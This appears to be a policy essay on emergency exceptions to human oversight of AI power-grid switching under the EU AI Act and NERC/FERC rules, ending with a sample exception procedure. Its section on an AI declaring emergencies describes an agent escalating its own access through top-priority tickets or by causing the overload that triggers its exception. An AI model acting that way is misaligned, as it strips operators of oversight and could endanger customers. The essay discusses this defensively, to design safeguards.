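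The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) also changes which systems count as safety components. It excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation, automation or convenience, but a system still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety. An AI that reroutes power would probably count even if its supplier described it as a tool for reducing losses, because a mistake could black out homes where people depend on medical equipment. The law's emphasis on the supplier's intended purpose leaves room for argument, however. The original Act's explanatory text excludes components used solely for cybersecurity, so software that isolates infected computers may fall outside these duties even when it disconnects something important.

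Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These organisations must also keep any of the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months.

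Article 14 does not let anyone suspend human oversight by declaring an emergency, but it does not require prior approval of every action either. Oversight measures have to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so a veto window or a well-tested automatic action could comply. No court has yet had to decide how short a veto window can be and still provide effective oversight. The experiments on hurried reviewers and the timing arithmetic would be useful evidence in such a case.

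*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that these provisions fit autonomous agents poorly because developers intend agents to work largely without people. It also notes that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The criticism is strongest for an agent that can choose among many tools and pursue a goal for hours. An AI system that can operate only a dozen listed switches is easier to fit under Article 14, since an engineer can check each possible action and build a stop control for it.

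### Article 46 and public security

Article 46 is the Act's main emergency exception for high-risk systems. It lets a national market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products on the market, authorise a particular system before completion of its conformity assessment, the formal check that it meets the Act's requirements. The request must be based on exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life, health or key infrastructure. The authorisation lasts for a limited period while the assessment continues, but the Act does not specify a number of days.

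In an urgent case, law enforcement or civil protection authorities can start using a system before they have authorisation, but they must request it without undue delay during or after the use. If the regulator refuses, they must stop immediately and discard the results. A private grid company cannot use this faster route. Discarding results is also a weaker remedy on a grid than in an office, because deleting a switching plan does not reconnect the customers it cut off.

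The exception in Article 46 still requires human oversight, because the regulator can authorise a system only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, including Article 14. Suppliers of AI for critical infrastructure normally carry out the conformity assessment themselves. A utility could therefore start using a system earlier, but would still need a reviewer. The regulator must inform the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object.

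The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An ordinary control-room assistant would not meet that condition just because an attack had made the grid a national concern. The same text defines a serious incident to include a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Under the Act as passed in 2024, the supplier has to report such a disruption within two days of learning about it. A blackout that ends the same evening may not count as irreversible, though it would still be a serious incident if someone died.

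| Rule | Who declares | What it waives | How long | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERC's exceptional circumstances | The utility | Parts of the security controls | No fixed limit | The utility's own evidence |
| Load shedding under NERC's standards | The operator on shift | A manager's permission | As long as needed | Logs and calls, plus a report at 100 MW or more |
| Article 14 | Nobody | Nothing | Not applicable | Automatic logs |
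| Article 46, normal route | A national regulator, on request | Finishing the assessment before use | A limited period | Notice to the Commission and member states |
| Article 46, urgent route | Police or civil protection authorities | Authorisation before use | Until the regulator decides | A request without undue delay |

A utility has to write its own rule for letting an AI system act with less review for half an hour and then taking that permission back, because there is no such rule in the Act, the NERC standards or the joint agency guidance of December 2025. The closest models are the procedures that computer engineers use for emergency access and emergency changes.

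### Emergency access and emergency changes

Emergency access gives someone rights they do not normally have. Suppose a server that controls switching fails at 02:10 and the only engineer awake cannot normally log in to it. She opens the emergency account with her own hardware key and enters the incident number and a reason. The login system gives her access to that server and its backup for an hour, and alerts a security manager. It also copies everything she does to a log she cannot edit. At 03:10 it ends her session and changes the password. By the end of the week, a colleague who was not involved compares the log with her stated reason.

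Each part of this procedure prevents a different problem. Recording her name makes someone responsible, which a shared password would not. Her stated reason lets the reviewer judge whether she did more than the repair required. Limiting her to two servers contains the damage if an intruder has stolen her key, and her rights end automatically, so nobody has to remember to remove them. The same controls apply to an AI agent, but the name recorded should be that of the person who allowed it to act.

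An emergency change procedure lets an engineer alter a live system before the normal review. The change stays in place after her access expires, so a temporary firewall rule might still be there two years later, when nobody remembers what it was for. The procedure should therefore set a date by which the engineer either puts the change through the normal review or removes it.

Automatically undoing the change on that date can be dangerous. Removing an urgent patch would reopen the flaw, and reversing a switching operation might overload the line it had relieved. A safer rule is to end the AI system's permission under the exception automatically but leave the equipment as it is until a person has checked it.

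Utilities can also reduce the need for emergency changes by authorising some changes in advance. NERC's new standard for managing changes allows this for certain changes to a company's security controls. NERC gives the example of virtual machines (computers that exist only in software) that receive patches automatically as soon as they start. If engineers have already reviewed a change and its conditions, nobody has to declare an emergency to make it.

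### How exceptions become routine

Hospitals have long faced this problem because a doctor may need a patient's record before anyone can grant access. In 2006, Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg studied the access logs of a hospital records system and found that staff used its exceptions too often for them to count as exceptions. Many of the recorded reasons were standard phrases or uninformative, and the log was too large to check for misuse. Doctors open far more records than operators open breakers, so a utility should expect fewer cases. But the study shows why requiring staff to enter a reason is not enough, since a reviewer can't learn anything from the entries if most of them just say "urgent".

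Frequent use of an exception usually means the normal rule is wrong. If operators invoke an overload exception every hot afternoon, the overloads are part of ordinary operation, and the utility should add capacity or write a normal procedure for them. The utility should count how often each person and each AI system uses an exception, and set a number of uses that triggers a review of the normal rule.

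Vague triggers make routine use of an exception more likely. The word "similar" in NERC's definition covers emergencies that its list leaves out, but two managers could easily disagree about what it includes. "Severe weather" is also a poor trigger for an AI system. Suppose the utility has 60 days of weather warnings a year and only a few of them cause trouble on the grid. An exception covering all 60 days would remove prior approval for 1,440 hours, about a sixth of the year.

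The follow-up often fails for lack of staff. Suppose a utility uses emergency access six times a month, each review takes three hours, and the responsible manager has ten hours a month for them. The reviews need 18 hours, so the backlog grows by eight hours a month, and after a year 32 cases are waiting. The utility can suspend the AI system's emergency exceptions while any review of its emergency actions is overdue. People should keep their own emergency access during that time, because an engineer may need it to end an outage and blocking it would be reckless. The suspension also gives managers who want the AI to act quickly a reason to finish the reviews.

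An emergency exception with an expiry date can still last indefinitely if there is no limit on renewals. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979. Under American law, such a declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed this one every year for more than four decades. Each renewal may have been justified, but the yearly deadline did not end the emergency. An exception for an AI system should allow only one or two short extensions, each approved by someone other than the person who declared the exception.

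### When the AI declares the emergency

An AI agent that can declare an emergency can remove human review of its own actions. This could happen without malice or unusual intelligence. An organisation might connect an agent to its incident-management software so that it can open tickets, while the access system automatically loosens its rules whenever a ticket has the highest priority. The agent would then gain new access rights by opening a top-priority ticket. If its developers had rewarded it for ending outages quickly, training might have reinforced this behaviour.

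Even if the AI cannot declare an emergency itself, it can still influence whether the exception applies. A supervisor might declare an emergency based on the AI's summary, but an attacker may have misled the AI. The AI's own actions might also create the condition that triggers the exception. For example, it might switch power onto a line, overload it, and then qualify to act without approval because the line is overloaded.

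The trigger should therefore come from instruments that the AI cannot alter, and a named person should confirm it. The AI can ask for the exception, but separate software should grant it, count the AI's actions and end the exception on time. If the AI caused the overload, the exception should not apply, because the overload is evidence that the AI's model of the grid may be wrong. Given the Kiro case at AWS, the utility should also test whether the AI can reach the equipment by another route.

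### Wide discretion or narrow triggers

People who favour wide discretion can point to emergencies that nobody foresaw. In Spain in April 2025, an exception tied to the fixed voltage limits would have started too late. An experienced operator may sense that something is wrong before any reading crosses a threshold. A strict rule can also make her hesitate, especially if she expects to be blamed for breaking it.

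But wide discretion makes it hard to tell good judgement from convenience. FERC faced a version of this dispute in its March 2026 order, although that order concerned equipment that cannot meet a security rule, not emergencies. Companies had needed approval for each exception. NERC proposed to let them decide when a system could not meet a rule and choose another protection. It also wanted to add this exception to six requirements that had never had one, in addition to the nine that did.

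The Edison Electric Institute, which represents electric companies, argued partly on safety grounds, saying that waiting for approval could delay security improvements. FERC agreed that the old process needed streamlining but objected that only audits would show regulators how often companies used the exception. It let companies use the exception without case-by-case approval, on condition that NERC set clear criteria, required companies to report each use and the protection they had chosen, and sent FERC an annual summary. The order is too recent to show whether this works. The approach would suit emergencies well because it leaves the decision with the people on the spot and lets regulators see it soon afterwards.

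The invented utility can estimate how many more wrong actions a broad trigger would let through than a narrow one. Suppose its broad trigger, based on weather, removes review for 1,440 hours a year, while a narrow one based on line loading removes it for 12 hours. During the other 1,428 hours, the AI system proposes one switching action every ten hours, or about 143 in total. If 10% are wrong and a reviewer would have stopped 80% of those, the broad trigger lets through about 11 more wrong actions a year. If the narrow trigger misses one real emergency a year, the broad one is better only if missing that emergency does more than 11 times as much harm as a wrong action. This estimate leaves out the sound actions that a reviewer would have refused or delayed. Counting them would make the broad trigger look somewhat better.

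Missing the trigger also does limited harm, because the utility only falls back on its normal rules. The operator can still approve the AI's proposals one by one, switch lines herself or shed load. This is the best reason to give operators wide discretion over their own actions but give an AI system only narrow triggers for acting without approval. The argument is weaker if the utility has cut so many staff that nobody can do the work by hand, but a broader exception would only hide that staffing problem.

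### A sample exception for rerouting power

When less than about six minutes remain for a decision, prior approval costs the invented utility more than acting at once, so this is a natural threshold for its exception. The following page is an illustration, and another utility would have to measure its own figures.

| | Exception for AI switching on an overloaded line |
|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Two separate meters show a line above its rating, no more than 6 minutes remain for a decision, and the grid matches a condition that engineers have tested |
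| **Does not count** | A weather warning, a staff shortage, an unconfirmed message, or an overload that followed the AI system's own switching |
| **Who declares it** | The shift supervisor, with her own hardware key and a stated reason. The AI system may request it but cannot declare or extend it |
| **What changes** | A 60-second veto window replaces prior approval for 12 listed switches |
| **Limits** | One switch at a time and two in total. No customer may lose power, and no other line may go above 90% of its rating |
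| **What stays in force** | Locks on lines under repair, protection relays, the stop control and full logging |
| **Expiry** | After 30 minutes, or once the line has stayed below 95% of its rating for 5 minutes, whichever comes first. The duty manager may extend it once, by 30 minutes, without raising the limit of two switches |
| **At expiry** | The AI system loses the permission. The switches stay as they are until an operator decides |
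| **Record** | The meter readings, the supervisor's name and reason, and every proposal, veto and action, stored where the AI system cannot change them |
| **Review** | An engineer who was not on shift reports within 5 working days. If the report is late, nobody can use the exception until it arrives |
| **End date** | 30 June 2027, or earlier if anyone updates the AI system or changes the listed equipment |

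Suppose that at 15:00 a line is at 108% of its rating and will disconnect at 15:08. Each switching operation takes two minutes, which leaves six minutes to decide. The supervisor checks the trigger and declares the exception at 15:01. The AI system proposes closing a switch, nobody objects, and the operation finishes at 15:04. If the line is still overloaded, a second operation could finish at 15:07. A third would come too late, so the limit is two operations.

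If the load instead falls to 93% after the first operation and stays there, the permission ends at 15:09. The operator then has to decide whether to leave the switch closed overnight. She follows the normal review process, because the time pressure that justified the exception has gone.

Almost none of this utility's reviewers could complete a full check in 60 seconds. The veto window lets the supervisor stop only obvious mistakes, such as switching near a crew she has just spoken to. Most of the protection comes from the short list of switches, the physical locks and the testing beforehand, so the utility should not count the veto as a proper review when it reports how often people check the AI's actions.

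The engineer who reviews the case should check whether the trigger conditions were met and whether the switching helped. She should also check whether an earlier alarm would have left time for normal approval. If the line had been warming up since 14:30 and the first alarm came at 15:00, the utility should set the alarm to go off earlier rather than widen the exception. She then has to confirm that the permission ended in the access system as well as on the screen, by sending a harmless test command from the AI system and checking that the equipment rejects it.
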